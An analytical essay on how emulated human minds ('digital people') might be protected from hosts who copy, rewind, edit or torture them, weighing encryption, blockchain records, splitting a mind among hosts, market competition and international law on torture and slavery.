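A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* proposed using a blockchain to control copying. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together by adding blocks of entries. In the common version, each new block takes a lot of computing power, so a long stretch of the record is hard to forge.

The woman would insist on read and write access to the blockchain. Every so often she would post her name, a hash of her current state and a pointer to her previous post, then refuse to continue until many more blocks had appeared. If she found too many posts in her name, she would know that somebody was running other versions of her, and she could stop. She could also use the dates on the blocks to estimate roughly how fast she was running. Hosts that treated people well could build a reputation on the blockchain, and she might allow more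 copies of herself on their machines.

But her host controls her connection, so it can show her a fake record. It would cut off the real one somewhere before her other posts and add its own blocks. The commenter admits this is possible but relies on the fake needing a lot of computing power. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because one fake record can fool any number of people, and computing power that is expensive today may be cheap to a host that starts her snapshot decades from now. A host could also run her much more slowly than it claimed, giving it longer to produce each block. The commenter suspects that a different kind of blockchain, which relies on people with money at stake in it instead of computing power, would solve some of this.

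Even a genuine record limits only the number of different versions of her, because exact copies given the same inputs would all write the same post.

### Attacks that go through the front door

The host can also attack her through ordinary messages. Christiano imagines an attacker trying trillions of inputs on the home's software until one makes it hand over her code. He thinks this would be fatal with today's software engineering unless the home were extremely simple, though he expects people to learn to write secure homes before they can make the cryptography fast enough. A single timeline would limit how often an attacker could try this on her, but if thousands of people live in the same model of home, the attacker can practise on an empty one.

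She might also be tricked into revealing her code even if the software works perfectly. An attacker could convince her that her home is failing and that he can save her only if she sends him her unencrypted code. She could prepare by making herself unable to read her own code, or by restricting herself in other ways, but Christiano thinks that enough persuasion would probably still get her into trouble. A single timeline matters a great deal here, because if the attacker cannot rewind her, she will remember his first story when he tries a second.

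Her own words may help him make up for this. Another commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* pointed out that an attacker can collect her conversations and train a model on them to imitate her. A model already trained on many other people may need surprisingly little data from her. The attacker can then try thousands of stories on the model and tell her only the best one. The model can't reveal a password she has never mentioned, but the attacker only needs it to predict which story she would believe.

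The commenter suggested passing everything she says through a program that rephrases it to remove traces of her personality. She could also talk only to people who would keep little of what she said. The commenter conceded that both measures would make it hard to keep friends. It's also hard to see how anyone could get to know her through the rephrasing program.

### Is a secure home a solitary cell?

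If the messages are bad enough, she can ignore them and stay at home. One commenter objected that this is solitary confinement, and that her only alternative is to shut herself down. Christiano replied that two people in separate homes could have a call that felt like sitting in the same room. The commenter then asked who would provide the connection, since it would run through the captor's machine.

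Christiano accepts that a captive wouldn't get to talk to her friends, though she could pause herself or find something to do in her home. If she and a friend both live in secure homes, each can keep a private key there and use it to prove who they are. The captor can still cut their line, but he can't listen in or impersonate the friend without stealing the friend's key. Christiano adds that where people sometimes get kidnapped, some doubt about who is calling is "just part of life as a digital person".

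Other commenters wondered whether she could have company inside the home. She would have the same power over an unprotected guest that her host would have over her without encryption. If the guest brought a secure home along, the two slowdowns would multiply, so if each home made its occupant ten times slower, the guest would be a hundred times slower. She would also need a trustworthy copy of the guest, and her captor might be the only person offering one. Somebody suggested that she make a companion from a modified copy of herself, which wouldn't require the captor's help, but the companion would be locked in too.

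The objection seems stronger when applied to a prison than to ordinary life. With a decent host, she has calls and visitors like anyone else. If the host is bad, she still has a quiet house where she can sleep as long as she likes. That is a poor life, but far better than what the same host could do to her without the encrypted home.

Christiano would prefer that people control their own hardware, which he calls "plan A". But he guesses that most digital people would live packed together in something like cities, so they could talk without long delays, and would have to rely on somebody else's infrastructure. He expects them to depend mostly on trust, and only a few to use this kind of cryptography.

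### Why a single timeline endangers backups

A single timeline makes backups nearly useless against a host that deletes people. Suppose the cloud company erases the woman, and her brother has a copy of her encrypted state from last year. The scheme is designed to prevent him from starting that copy with new inputs. In the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, a commenter worked out that under the trusted counter he could still bring her back, but only by feeding the copy every signed input she had received since then, in the same order, until it caught up with her. The company has those inputs and is unlikely to give them to him after deleting her.

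The commenter suggested letting a group of trusted people declare the main version lost, after which an old backup could start afresh. The digital person would lose everything since the backup was made, which could be ten years. The group would also gain a power she had just taken from her host. If its members could be bribed or fooled, they could declare her dead and start a second version of her.

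Because she has the right to permit copies, she could also make a single backup while she is safe, tie it to a second counting device, and leave both with her brother, switched off. The copy could start only once from that state and would have a single timeline of its own, so nobody could use it for rewinding. She would still lose whatever had happened since she made it. Her brother could start it while she was alive, but he would get only one other version of her, in a secure home, and not an endless supply.

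### The copy from before

None of these protections cover the clinic's original file or the copy that its employee sold. A single timeline also protects her only from the moment she sets up the quantum secret. Christiano notes that someone with a copy from before then could make many more copies and set up a separate secret for each one. Each would then have a single timeline, but there could still be a thousand copies. He isn't sure whether an attacker with an early copy could also break the protection of the version that set up her own secret, but he thinks extra work could prevent it.

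An old copy puts the protected woman at risk, and is at risk itself. The attacker who wanted a model of her for rehearsing his stories can now use the copy, which is better than a model. He can rewind it as often as he likes until he finds a story it falls for, then tell her only that one. The copy also knows her passwords and childhood secrets, so it could answer any question her brother might ask to check that he was talking to his sister. She can limit the damage by choosing new keys and passwords as soon as she is encrypted. Her character will change more slowly, so for years the copy might remain a good guide to what she would believe.

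Destroying the old copies would solve all this, but nobody can prove they have done it. The clinic can wipe a disk in front of witnesses and still have another elsewhere. The protection is therefore strongest for someone who first runs inside an enclave or a secure home, and weakest for someone who has already run unprotected on several companies' machines.

### Would anyone steal a mind they could not exploit?

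Several of these weaknesses arise when the host has no reason to keep the digital person alive. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* raised this as a general objection. Somebody steals a digital person to get something out of her, and if she refuses to run on his terms, he has no reason to run her or even to keep the file. So the scheme protects her only from people who are willing to enslave her but would hesitate to delete her, and there may not be many of those.

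The reply was that such a thief would not take her at all. If everyone knows that stolen minds are useless, a cheap hosting company can't make money by secretly putting its customers to work. The commenter agreed that this was a good point but still worried about deletion. Deterrence is probably the best argument for the whole scheme, because it doesn't require encryption to save anyone who has already been captured.

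*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015) is a piece of fiction about an emulated man, LoadBear, who lets anybody download and run him on certain terms. They may not torture him, they must let him contact outsiders, and they must give him a fair chance to pay off the cost of running him. If they break the terms, he won't cooperate, so abuse isn't worth the computing time. But LoadBear has no protection except his word. A host could start him thousands of times, with a different fake outsider on the line each time, until it found a version that convinced him it was keeping the terms. The operators in "Lena" find their cooperative script this way. Encryption that held LoadBear to a single timeline would make his first refusal count, because the host couldn't restart him and try again.

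How well the argument works depends on what the thief wants.

A thief who wants money is the easiest host to discourage. He can't pick out the one copy in a thousand that agrees to work, give a worker years of pain in an afternoon, or sell her skills a million times over. He can still threaten to delete her unless she works, and she might well comply. But he would then have a single resentful worker whose thoughts he couldn't check, and carrying out the threat would destroy what he had stolen. This discourages him only if he believes her encryption will hold. Christiano allows that a mistaken assumption, a badly written program or a gigantic future computer could break it, and a patient thief might store encrypted minds cheaply until that happened.

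Encryption denies curious hosts nearly everything they want. An administrator can't look through a digital person's memories, and a scientist can't put the same person through two versions of an experiment. Neither has much reason to steal the encrypted file, because it looks like random numbers.

Blackmail gets easier in some ways. The blackmailer can no longer send her husband recordings of her real suffering, but he can threaten to delete her unless her husband pays, and a single timeline makes that threat worse because her husband can't restore a backup. The blackmailer can also prove that he has her, because her home lets her sign a message with a key that no imitation would have. She could refuse to sign, if she understood what was happening and was willing to risk her life.

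The argument is weakest against cruelty, because a sadist never wanted any work from her. The home itself protects her from him. He can't hurt her through her senses or see how she reacts, and she can sleep if he cuts her off from everyone. He might delete her out of frustration, or run her worst recorded day over and over, though he couldn't watch it. Some sadists would find no satisfaction in that, but others might be satisfied just believing that she was suffering.

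## What else could protect a digital person from its host?

Christiano expects strong encryption to stay too expensive for most digital people. In *Secure homes for digital people* he hopes that "with luck" they will be able to feel secure for other reasons, but he says little about what those might be. In an online discussion about how to stop people torturing emulations, one participant sorted the remedies into the state, technical security, and changes to human nature. Besides encryption, technical security might involve a digital person owning her machine or dividing herself among several hosts. She could also try to make abuse unprofitable by moving to a competing host or refusing to work.

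Each remedy has to work in the cases that make encryption attractive, such as when a host is running a digital person where nobody knows to look, or when a thief already has a copy of her. Each remedy also requires her to trust somebody, so it matters who that is and what they could do to her.

### Owning the machine

Biological people have this defence because they carry their brains with them. Christiano's "plan A" would give digital people the same protection, but he expects most of them to share infrastructure to avoid long delays when they talk.

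The delays matter more the faster a digital person runs. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so exchanging a question and answer with a friend 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. At human speed, nobody would notice. Two people running a thousand times faster would wait 10 seconds for every reply, and would have to live within 20 kilometres of each other to cut the wait to a fifth of a second. Space near one's friends would presumably be expensive, as it is in any city, and most residents would rent. Somebody content to live at human speed could keep her machine in her brother's cellar without noticing the delays.

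She might even be able to afford it. In the story about LoadBear, the emulated man who lets strangers run him, the memory to hold one person costs about $20,000 in 2040 and the processors cost $60, which together is roughly the price of a car. Electricity costs another $2,000 for each year the person experiences. The hardware prices are guesses based on extending past trends.

A machine she really controls would protect her from more than encryption can, because no company could pause her or switch her off. But she can't guard the machine while she is paused, and she can't replace a broken power supply unless she has a robot body. Whoever repairs the machine may have all seven powers over her during the repair. She still depends on the chip maker and the electricity company.

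The machine in the cellar is probably connected to a network too, and anyone who breaks into it remotely becomes her host. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, consider the same weakness on the scale of countries. They think the risks of emulation are closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal.

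Conquering a digital population would be more profitable than conquering a human one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that an army that massacres a human population destroys what those people could have produced, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can leave the hardware intact and take over its output. A government that fears losing a war therefore needs secure computers, as does a digital person who fears losing her machine, and this shared need might give her some powerful allies.

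Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that developing emulation openly would be safer if computers can be made secure, but may be more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness. In either case, openness would let outsiders check the program that runs a digital person for hidden commands, but anyone who stole a copy of her would already have the software to run it.

Eckersley and Sandberg would also prefer emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would protect individuals too, since an early host could not run a person fast enough to make them experience years of solitude in a weekend. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before anybody fully understands them. Hosts would then be bad at editing the minds they run.

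None of this helps the copy that the clinic's employee sold, because it runs on the thief's machine, which the original woman's protections don't cover.

### Laws, and the people who enforce them

She could also own her hardware in a weaker sense, by having a legal right to a machine in somebody else's building. In a 2014 passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg wrote that the ethical way to handle emulations would be to require strict privacy for them and give them legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". He added that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

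If the law treated a digital person's hardware as her body, switching it off would be closer to an assault than to ending a contract. A court can also order people to act, which encryption can't do. It could make the cloud company keep her running during a dispute, or restore her from a backup after an illegal deletion.

Law can also help against the theft of copies, though it can do little for stolen copies until somebody finds them. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, so a thief could face much more serious consequences than a copyright claim. They also consider limiting the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, to discourage such copying. This would reduce the number of votes a thief could gain, but it would do so by taking votes away from the victims of the crime.

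The participant who sorted the remedies in the online discussion compared abuse of emulations with online gambling. A state could stop online gambling by banning computers, but if it keeps the internet, some illegal gambling will always continue and the police will always have to pursue it. Abuse by secret hosts would persist in the same way. Finding these hosts might require the state to inspect private computers, which would bring it into conflict with encryption.

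Chomanski has a more basic objection to Sandberg's proposal. People want legal and technical protections because they can't trust whoever has power over an emulation, but the same kinds of people would have to set up and enforce those protections. If they could be trusted to put an emulation's interests before their own, he asks, why couldn't her creators be trusted to do so too?

He rejects leaving the creators of emulations alone, but he also rejects banning their work, because a ban would give up any benefits and might leave the field to black markets. A state could instead license creators, monitor them, and punish those who abuse emulations. He looks at existing institutions to judge how well this might work.

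Some philosophers have proposed licences for parents. Chomanski uses Christopher Freiman's reply that even if good standards of parenting exist, politics often determines what governments do. If making emulations brought money or prestige, interested groups would try to take over the licensing body. Chomanski admits the argument is speculative in the case of parents, because parental licences are only a proposal.

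To assess monitoring, he looks at child protection. He reports that several studies found no effect on children's wellbeing from investigations or from laws requiring people to report suspected abuse, and he cites anecdotes about officials who abused their position. He expects emulations to fare worse than children, because parents usually have a special bond with their children and society cares about children, while an emulation's creator may feel no such bond.

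He also considers the review boards that approve research on humans and animals. Some scholars strongly criticise the boards' record, and others complain that nobody has a workable way to measure whether the boards protect anyone.

Chomanski's evidence doesn't fully support his pessimism. An investigation that does nothing for the child concerned might still deter other parents, and a board might do good work even if nobody can measure its effects. His comparison of motives is more convincing. An emulation could have few friends outside, and he doubts that voters would bother to learn whether the government was protecting her. He also warns that the law might not cover emulated animals, since the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, rats and mice.

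His objection applies to encryption mainly at the beginning. Somebody has to write the obfuscated controller, encrypt the woman's first snapshot and destroy the readable copies, and any of these people could cheat. But they have to be honest only once, whereas a law needs honest and competent officials every time somebody breaks it, so the risk from dishonest or careless officials adds up over time. If there were, say, a 10% chance that the people who built her home were crooked, it would still be 10% after three centuries. Rival engineers can also inspect the code before she moves in, and it takes only one honest and competent inspector to warn her.

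Chomanski's objection applies more strongly to an enclave than to an obfuscated home, because a digital person in an enclave has to trust the chip's maker and whoever runs the key service for as long as she lives there.

Enforcers also don't need to be better people than hosts. An official on a fixed salary gains nothing from selling a digital person's work, while the cloud company might gain a lot. The official might be lazy or take a bribe, but the law at least gives the decision to someone with less reason to hurt her. Chomanski's own solution also relies on giving selfish people better incentives.

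### Leaving for a better host

Chomanski imagines companies that sell protection to emulations. If emulations can do valuable work, they will have money and want to spend some of it on safety. The companies would compete to offer good protection cheaply, and a dissatisfied customer could switch. Each company would also have a reason to watch how its rivals' customers were doing, because any who were neglected might switch to it. He suggests that emulations could choose their citizenship in the same way, with countries competing for their taxes.

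He calls these ideas schematic. For a woman who earns well and can speak to anyone she likes, they might work better than a single regulator she cannot leave. They work less well for people already completely in their hosts' power.

If her host pauses her, she can't switch agencies or know that she needs to, so somebody outside has to notice her silence. LoadBear's copies report on schedule to a network of their other selves. When the story takes place, 2,387 copies are running and another 182 have missed their reports. The running copies presume that most of the missing ones have been paused or deleted. A real agency could similarly expect a signed message from each customer every day and send a lawyer if one didn't arrive.

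A host that can copy her can easily get around the agency's check by letting one copy live normally and send the daily message, and putting another to work in secret. Encryption would prevent this if it held her to a single timeline, so the agency would protect her better if she were also encrypted.

Poverty is a harder problem. Hanson expects competition to push the wages of emulations down towards the cost of running them, and a worker whose wage only just covers her hardware can't pay for protection. She wouldn't pay a country much tax either. A charity or government could pay the agency for her, but she would then depend on goodwill, which Chomanski was trying to avoid.

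A digital person in a secret laboratory can't call anybody. Chomanski replies that secrecy would be a problem for any other system too, that creating emulations would take too many staff to keep quiet, and that agencies would find inventive ways to look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. The point about staff holds for a laboratory that creates emulations, but a thief who already has a copy needs only a computer. At the story's price of $2,000 a year, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one person running at normal speed would use about 1.5 kilowatts, the same as an electric heater. Monitoring would therefore have little chance of finding a sadist with one prisoner, though it might find a warehouse with a million.

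Agencies would also need someone to pay for the search, since a stolen copy may never have been anyone's customer. Chomanski proposes a solution for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. The law could let outsiders sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep some of the damages, so the abuser would pay for the search. This would work just as well for a human emulation who is paused or has no money. Chomanski recognises that it would also give people a financial interest in abuse. For example, an investigator who found a prisoner might wait for the damages to grow before telling anyone.

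A digital person could leave a bad host, but moving carries a risk that a human tenant doesn't face. If she is unencrypted, the old host sends her state to the new one and can secretly keep a copy. If she moves ten times, and each old host has a 10% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of them has kept a copy is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The version that left may be treated very well while an earlier version remains with an old host.

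A country can attract emulations by protecting them, but hosts can move too, and some may choose a country that doesn't check how employers treat their workers. An employer who controls a worker's computational state can take her there without her agreement.

Competition also doesn't protect somebody who doesn't want to leave. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult's. If employers want very compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass, whose members would all stay even though they were free to leave. Competition between employers would make this more likely, because those who hired the copies could undercut everybody else.

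### Splitting a mind among three hosts

If a digital person can't trust any single host, she could split her mind among several so that none of them has all of it. Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately, and multi-party computation lets the holders of those pieces calculate with the number without reassembling it. The hosts would share her mind in the same way that the key holders in an earlier section could share a key.

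The neuron whose charge should go from 8 to 12 can run on three hosts, A, B and C. They keep only the last two digits of every number, so 208 counts as 8. A computer splits the charge into three pieces, one for each host. It picks the first two, 45 and 70, at random and sets the third to 93 so that all three add up to 208. It also splits the incoming signals, worth 6, into 20, 33 and 53, which add up to 106. As before, each host works in quarters, adding three times its piece of the charge to four times its piece of the signals.

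| | A | B | C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 45 | 70 | 93 | 08 |
| Signals | 20 | 33 | 53 | 06 |
| 3 × charge + 4 × signals | 15 | 42 | 91 | 48 |

Forty-eight quarters make 12, which is correct, and no host has seen the 8, the 6 or the 12. Even if A and B pool their pieces, they learn nothing about the charge. Their pieces add up to 115, but without C's piece, the last two digits of the total are equally likely to be anything from 00 to 99.

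The woman can also talk without a key holder. When she speaks, each host sends its pieces of her words to the listener, who adds them up.

The hosts can add hidden numbers without contacting one another, but resetting a neuron that has fired means multiplying two hidden numbers. If the numbers are split into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₁ + y₂ + y₃, their product is the sum of nine terms. If each host has only one piece of each number, A can calculate x₁y₁ but not x₁y₂, because only B has y₂. A common solution is to give each host two of the three pieces of each number. A gets the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first. For each of the nine terms, at least one host then has both pieces. The hosts disguise their results with fresh random numbers and exchange messages to split the answer among themselves.

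With this arrangement, any two hosts have all three pieces between them. If they collude, they can add the pieces together to get an ordinary snapshot of her. They can then run it elsewhere with all seven powers, and the original woman would not notice.

More resource-intensive methods give each of the three hosts only one piece of the digital person, so all three would have to collude to read her, but any one of them can stop her by refusing to continue. If each host independently has a 10% chance of joining a conspiracy to read her and a separate 10% chance of abandoning her, there is a 0.1% chance that all three collude and about a 27% chance that at least one abandons her.

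- If each host has one piece, the chance that all three conspire is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one abandons her is about 27%.
- If each has two pieces, the chance that at least two conspire is 2.8%. The chance of losing her is also 2.8%, because any two hosts can rebuild her missing pieces and recruit a replacement.

These calculations assume that the hosts fail independently, but three subsidiaries of one company would not. Chomanski notes that some connections between providers can make a person safer, if they make one provider more likely to help when another refuses. A digital person might therefore be safest with three rival companies, preferably in rival countries.

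Splitting also makes gradual theft harder, such as when an employee of each host sells its piece in a different year. The hosts can make stolen pieces useless by regularly adding random numbers to their own pieces that together count as zero. If they add 10, 60 and 30, the pieces of the charge become 55, 30 and 23, which total 108 and so still represent the same charge. A thief who combines the old 45 with the new 30 and 23 gets 98 instead. The defence works only if the honest hosts delete their old pieces.

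In the simplest version, a host can still tamper with her as it could under FHE, by adding something to its piece. Stronger versions attach a check to each piece so that the honest hosts can detect the change and stop. The honest hosts can also refuse to return to an earlier state or repeat a step. Unless enough hosts collude to read her, this refusal prevents rewinding, including the exact replays that an obfuscated home allows.

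Exchanging messages between the hosts slows her down. Suppose her brain advances in steps of a millisecond, each step takes ten exchanges of messages, and the hosts are 1,000 kilometres apart. Each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, so each step takes at least 50 milliseconds, and she runs at no more than a fiftieth of human speed. Putting the three hosts in one building would remove most of the delay, but one burglar, fire or court order could then reach all of them.

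Christiano writes in *Secure homes for digital people* that the "real critical ingredient" of his counting device is that he trusts someone on the outside. Splitting a digital person among several hosts requires weaker trust, because she doesn't have to know which host is honest. But someone must hold all of her before she is split, and a thief who steals her before then has no reason to split her with other hosts.

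### Refusing to cooperate

A digital person without any of these protections can still refuse to work. In the story, LoadBear's terms forbid a host to edit or rewind him without his consent, and an agreement he makes while drunk doesn't count. If a host breaks the terms, LoadBear refuses to work, considers himself free of any debt and looks for another server. He has a reason to keep his side of the bargain, because a reputation for honesty makes people more willing to run other copies of him.

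Strikes work when an employer can't easily replace the workers. A host with a snapshot of a digital person can restart her from before she went on strike, as many times as it likes. In the story, renting the hardware for one person costs about $7,000 a year, or 80 cents an hour. Suppose a stolen worker would earn the host $40,000 a year above her running costs, and it takes an hour to find out whether a restarted version will cooperate. The host can afford 50,000 restarts before the search costs more than a year's profit. To make it give up, she would have to refuse in all but about one in 50,000 conversations.

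Copying makes this worse, because the host has to find a cooperative version only once. If it can put a hundred copies of that version to work, five million restarts can be worthwhile. Few people would refuse every time, and the host can choose the mood they wake up in.

Editing can remove a digital person's refusal without any search, because her determination to keep a promise and her memory of making it are both part of her state. LoadBear is safer than a real digital person might be, because nobody in his world knows how to edit an emulation's knowledge, beliefs or memories directly. A human trafficking ring still tries to adjust him so that he can't report its crimes. It fails, but the police find twenty damaged copies that nobody can yet cure.

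Bostrom and Shulman don't rely on any such limit, and expect that people may be able to reprogram the goals of digital minds directly. They also point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its weaknesses, then use the best attack on every other copy. LoadBear has made this easy by letting everybody download him. Anyone can run him and find out the passwords he invented so that his copies could recognise one another.

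Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of an edit and veto the edit. If a host made the woman love her employer, last year's version of her would probably find the change alarming. But a host that can edit the woman can also edit the earlier version, or restart it until it approves. Someone other than the host would have to run the earlier version, and she would have to trust them with a complete copy of her.

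Refusal could still help with a decent host that doesn't know what she would mind. It does little against a secret host. In the story, nobody can keep count of the LoadBears whose hosts have never let them contact the outside world.

### Changing the people who might hurt her

The remedies so far assume that some people will want to abuse digital minds. The participant who sorted the remedies expected that a society able to upload minds would be changing human nature anyway. Another participant thought people would choose to become more empathetic, because empathy would help them cooperate and they would have more to gain from cooperation. Cruelty would then become rarer without anyone having to secure the computers that digital people run on.

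But sadists who enjoy their cruelty would not volunteer, and ordinary people might hesitate too, for fear that becoming gentle would leave them at the mercy of those who hadn't. A state would therefore probably have to make everyone accept the remedy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that governments could use such technology to instil loyalty, and a state that could remove its citizens' cruelty could presumably remove their disobedience as well.

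A milder version is education. One participant thought people torture characters in computer games because they know nobody suffers, so the important thing is to teach them that an emulation is different. Another replied that people also abuse animals, children and spouses, whom they know to be conscious, and that an abuser with an emulation on a home computer would run almost no risk of being caught. Both may be right about different people. Teaching could reach a careless host who has never thought about what the program feels, but it wouldn't deter a sadist who wants the emulation because he believes it feels something.

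If better motives spread, they would protect even people whom no court or agency could find, including stolen copies on secret machines. But they would have to spread almost everywhere. If one person in a million still wanted to torture somebody, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and each could create as many victims as their hardware could run.

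## How does protection from a host differ from privacy against the state?

Privacy against the state mainly limits what officials can learn about people and what they may do with it. A court can demand a warrant before a search, keep the results out of a trial, or order the police to destroy their copies of what they found. A detective who reads ten years of a man's emails may learn about an affair, a debt or a crime, and may use what he learns against the man, but reading the emails doesn't change them or the man's mind.

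A detective who obtained a complete, readable snapshot of a digital person could run her on his own machine, question her as often as he liked and restore her after each attempt, none of which he could do with her emails. She wants secrecy for the usual reasons, but also because anyone who can read all of her can copy her into his own custody, edit her or force her to talk. That interest is closer to bodily integrity than to ordinary privacy. Bodily integrity is a person's claim that nobody may cut, drug or confine her body without her permission.

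A person can have either secrecy or integrity without the other. Under fully homomorphic encryption alone, a host can add pain to a mind it cannot read, so the woman in the cloud could be in agony while her thoughts stay perfectly secret. A novelist who publishes a frank memoir gives up much of her privacy, but no reader can run the memoir and hurt her. Confidentiality also lessens harm to privacy but not to integrity. An official who reads a woman's letters spares her part of the harm if he tells nobody, but a torturer who tells nobody is only harder to stop.

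Some states threaten more than secrecy. A tortured prisoner's main complaint is the torture, not what his interrogator learned. A host, in turn, may violate someone's privacy without threatening her integrity. If an administrator looks through the woman's memories of her wedding and does nothing else, he has wronged her in much the same way as a postman who steams open a letter.

But a host that spies on a digital person can easily harm her too. Police who have read a man's emails still have to find him, arrest him and hold him somewhere before they can hurt him, and a lawyer or a neighbour may notice. The host's administrator can hurt her from the keyboard he used to spy on her. A state that obtains a snapshot of her is in the same position, so a warrant to seize the snapshot would give it far more power over her than a warrant for her letters.

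### Torture by someone who is not an official

The best-known international ban on torture mainly concerns states. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain, physical or mental, for purposes such as getting information, punishing or intimidating someone, or discriminating against them. The definition applies only if a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts the pain, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

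The definition would cover a police force paying the cloud company to torture a confession out of the woman. It fits badly if a thief tortures a stolen copy of her in his flat because he enjoys it. No official takes part, and enjoyment is not among the listed purposes, although the words "such purposes as" might let a court add to the list. The Convention allows wider definitions in other treaties and national law, so the thief could still be guilty of an ordinary crime if the law counted his victim as a person.

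The Convention against Torture can also apply to a private host indirectly. The UN Committee against Torture's *General comment No. 2* (2007) holds a state responsible if its authorities know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that private people are torturing someone and fail to take proper care to prevent, investigate and punish it. The Committee has applied this principle to domestic violence and trafficking. It also tells states to prevent torture in "all contexts of custody or control", including schools, hospitals and homes for the elderly. A data centre full of people who cannot leave would be easy to add to that list. But if a host operates in secret, the authorities have no grounds to believe that torture is taking place, so the state is not responsible under this principle. The Committee's comments are also not binding on courts.

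The safeguards that the UN Committee against Torture recommends for prisoners would also suit digital people well. They include an official register of detainees, independent lawyers and doctors, contact with relatives, and outside inspections. A register of digital prisoners would have to list every copy separately. The Committee also mentions videotaping all interrogations. Under the Convention, torture victims have a right to complain, but a digital person whose host has restored her to an earlier state does not know that she has anything to complain about. She could find out from a recording that the host could not alter.

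The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines torture without mentioning officials. The victim must be "in the custody or under the control of the accused", as a digital person is under her host's control, and the torturer needs no particular purpose. But the Court can treat torture as a crime against humanity only if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which must involve many such acts and follow the policy of a state or an organisation. A company that tortured thousands of digital people to make them work might meet this test, but an individual who tortured one copy for pleasure would not.

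### When control over a person amounts to slavery

Ownership is a natural way to think about hosts, because a host may own the machine and may believe it owns the program too. Article 1 of the 1926 Slavery Convention (US State Department, *Treaty Series No. 778*) defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Neither the Convention nor the Rome Statute, which borrows this definition, requires that someone to be a state official.

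Slavery does not require a legal owner either. In *Slavery Convention*, the legal scholar Jean Allain explains that international courts now accept that a person can be a slave in a country where nobody can legally own people. In the legal definition of slavery, "status" refers to the law and "condition" to the facts, so the test is whether somebody controls a person in a way that amounts to possession.

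In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of mostly lawyers and historians, described such control in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. The controller significantly deprives a person of liberty, for a period the person cannot foresee, and intends to exploit her. Evidence can include selling her, using her labour, lending her out for profit, leaving her to an heir, or disposing of her afterwards. A host that sold copies of the woman, put them to work and deleted them when they were no longer useful would be doing most of these things.

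The guidelines treat deception, like force, as a means of control. Miguel Acevedo, the scanned man in the story "Lena", works cheerfully because his operators lie to him about the year. Under the guidelines, he would probably count as a slave even while nobody was threatening him.

A decent host would not be a slaveholder under this definition, because a slaveholder must exercise the powers with intent to exploit. The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery also excludes an employer's legitimate management of workers. The law therefore does not cover power that a host holds but never uses, although the republican objection does. It also does not cover the administrator who only reads the woman's memories, so she would have to rely on privacy law against him.

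### Constitutions that bind only governments

Under the state-action doctrine, most rights in the US Constitution restrain only the government and people acting on its behalf. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against racial discrimination by inns and theatres. It reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment restricts the actions of states, and so gave Congress no power over how private owners treated their customers.

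The same doctrine limits the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In Burdeau v. McDowell (1921), private people broke into a man's safes and desk and gave his papers to the Justice Department, and the Supreme Court let the government keep and use them. By that reasoning, a cloud company that read the woman's memories on its own initiative and offered them to the police would not have violated her Fourth Amendment rights, though it might have broken a privacy statute or its contract with her.

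The Constitution also usually doesn't require a government to protect one private person from another. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had recorded signs of abuse for months and left him at home. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the county had not violated his right to due process, because his father, not the state, had hurt him. The Court said that a state does owe some protection to people it holds in custody, such as prisoners. A digital person abused by a private host would be in Joshua's position, even if the police had ignored her calls.

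The Thirteenth Amendment is an exception because it says that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude shall "exist" within the United States, without specifying whom the ban applies to. It therefore binds private people directly, and a host that enslaved someone could not defend itself by saying it wasn't the government.

American courts have sometimes read "involuntary servitude" narrowly, though. In United States v. Kozminski (1988), the victims were two men with intellectual disabilities who had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, and eventually for no pay. The Supreme Court held that the criminal laws then in force covered only labour compelled by physical force, legal coercion, or threats of either. Congress passed a broader law against forced labour in 2000, but it still concerns coercion. A host that makes 5,000 copies of a worker and keeps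 the one that agrees to work has not obviously coerced that copy. The Thirteenth Amendment also does not address a host that wants no work from its victim.

Legislatures could still protect digital people, for example by extending to hosts the criminal laws that already punish private kidnappers. Under the state-action doctrine, the Constitution would not require them to do so, except in cases of slavery or servitude.

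### What European states must do about private abuse

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds states, not private people, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from one another as well as leave them alone.

In X and Y v. the Netherlands (1985), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had violated a girl's right to respect for private life because its criminal law left her without effective protection. A man had raped the sixteen-year-old, who had a mental disability, in the privately run home where she lived. Dutch law required the victim herself to file a complaint before a prosecution could go ahead, but she was not capable of filing one and her father could not do it for her. A digital person paused by her host also lives in a private institution and cannot complain, so she would need the law to let somebody else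 complain for her.

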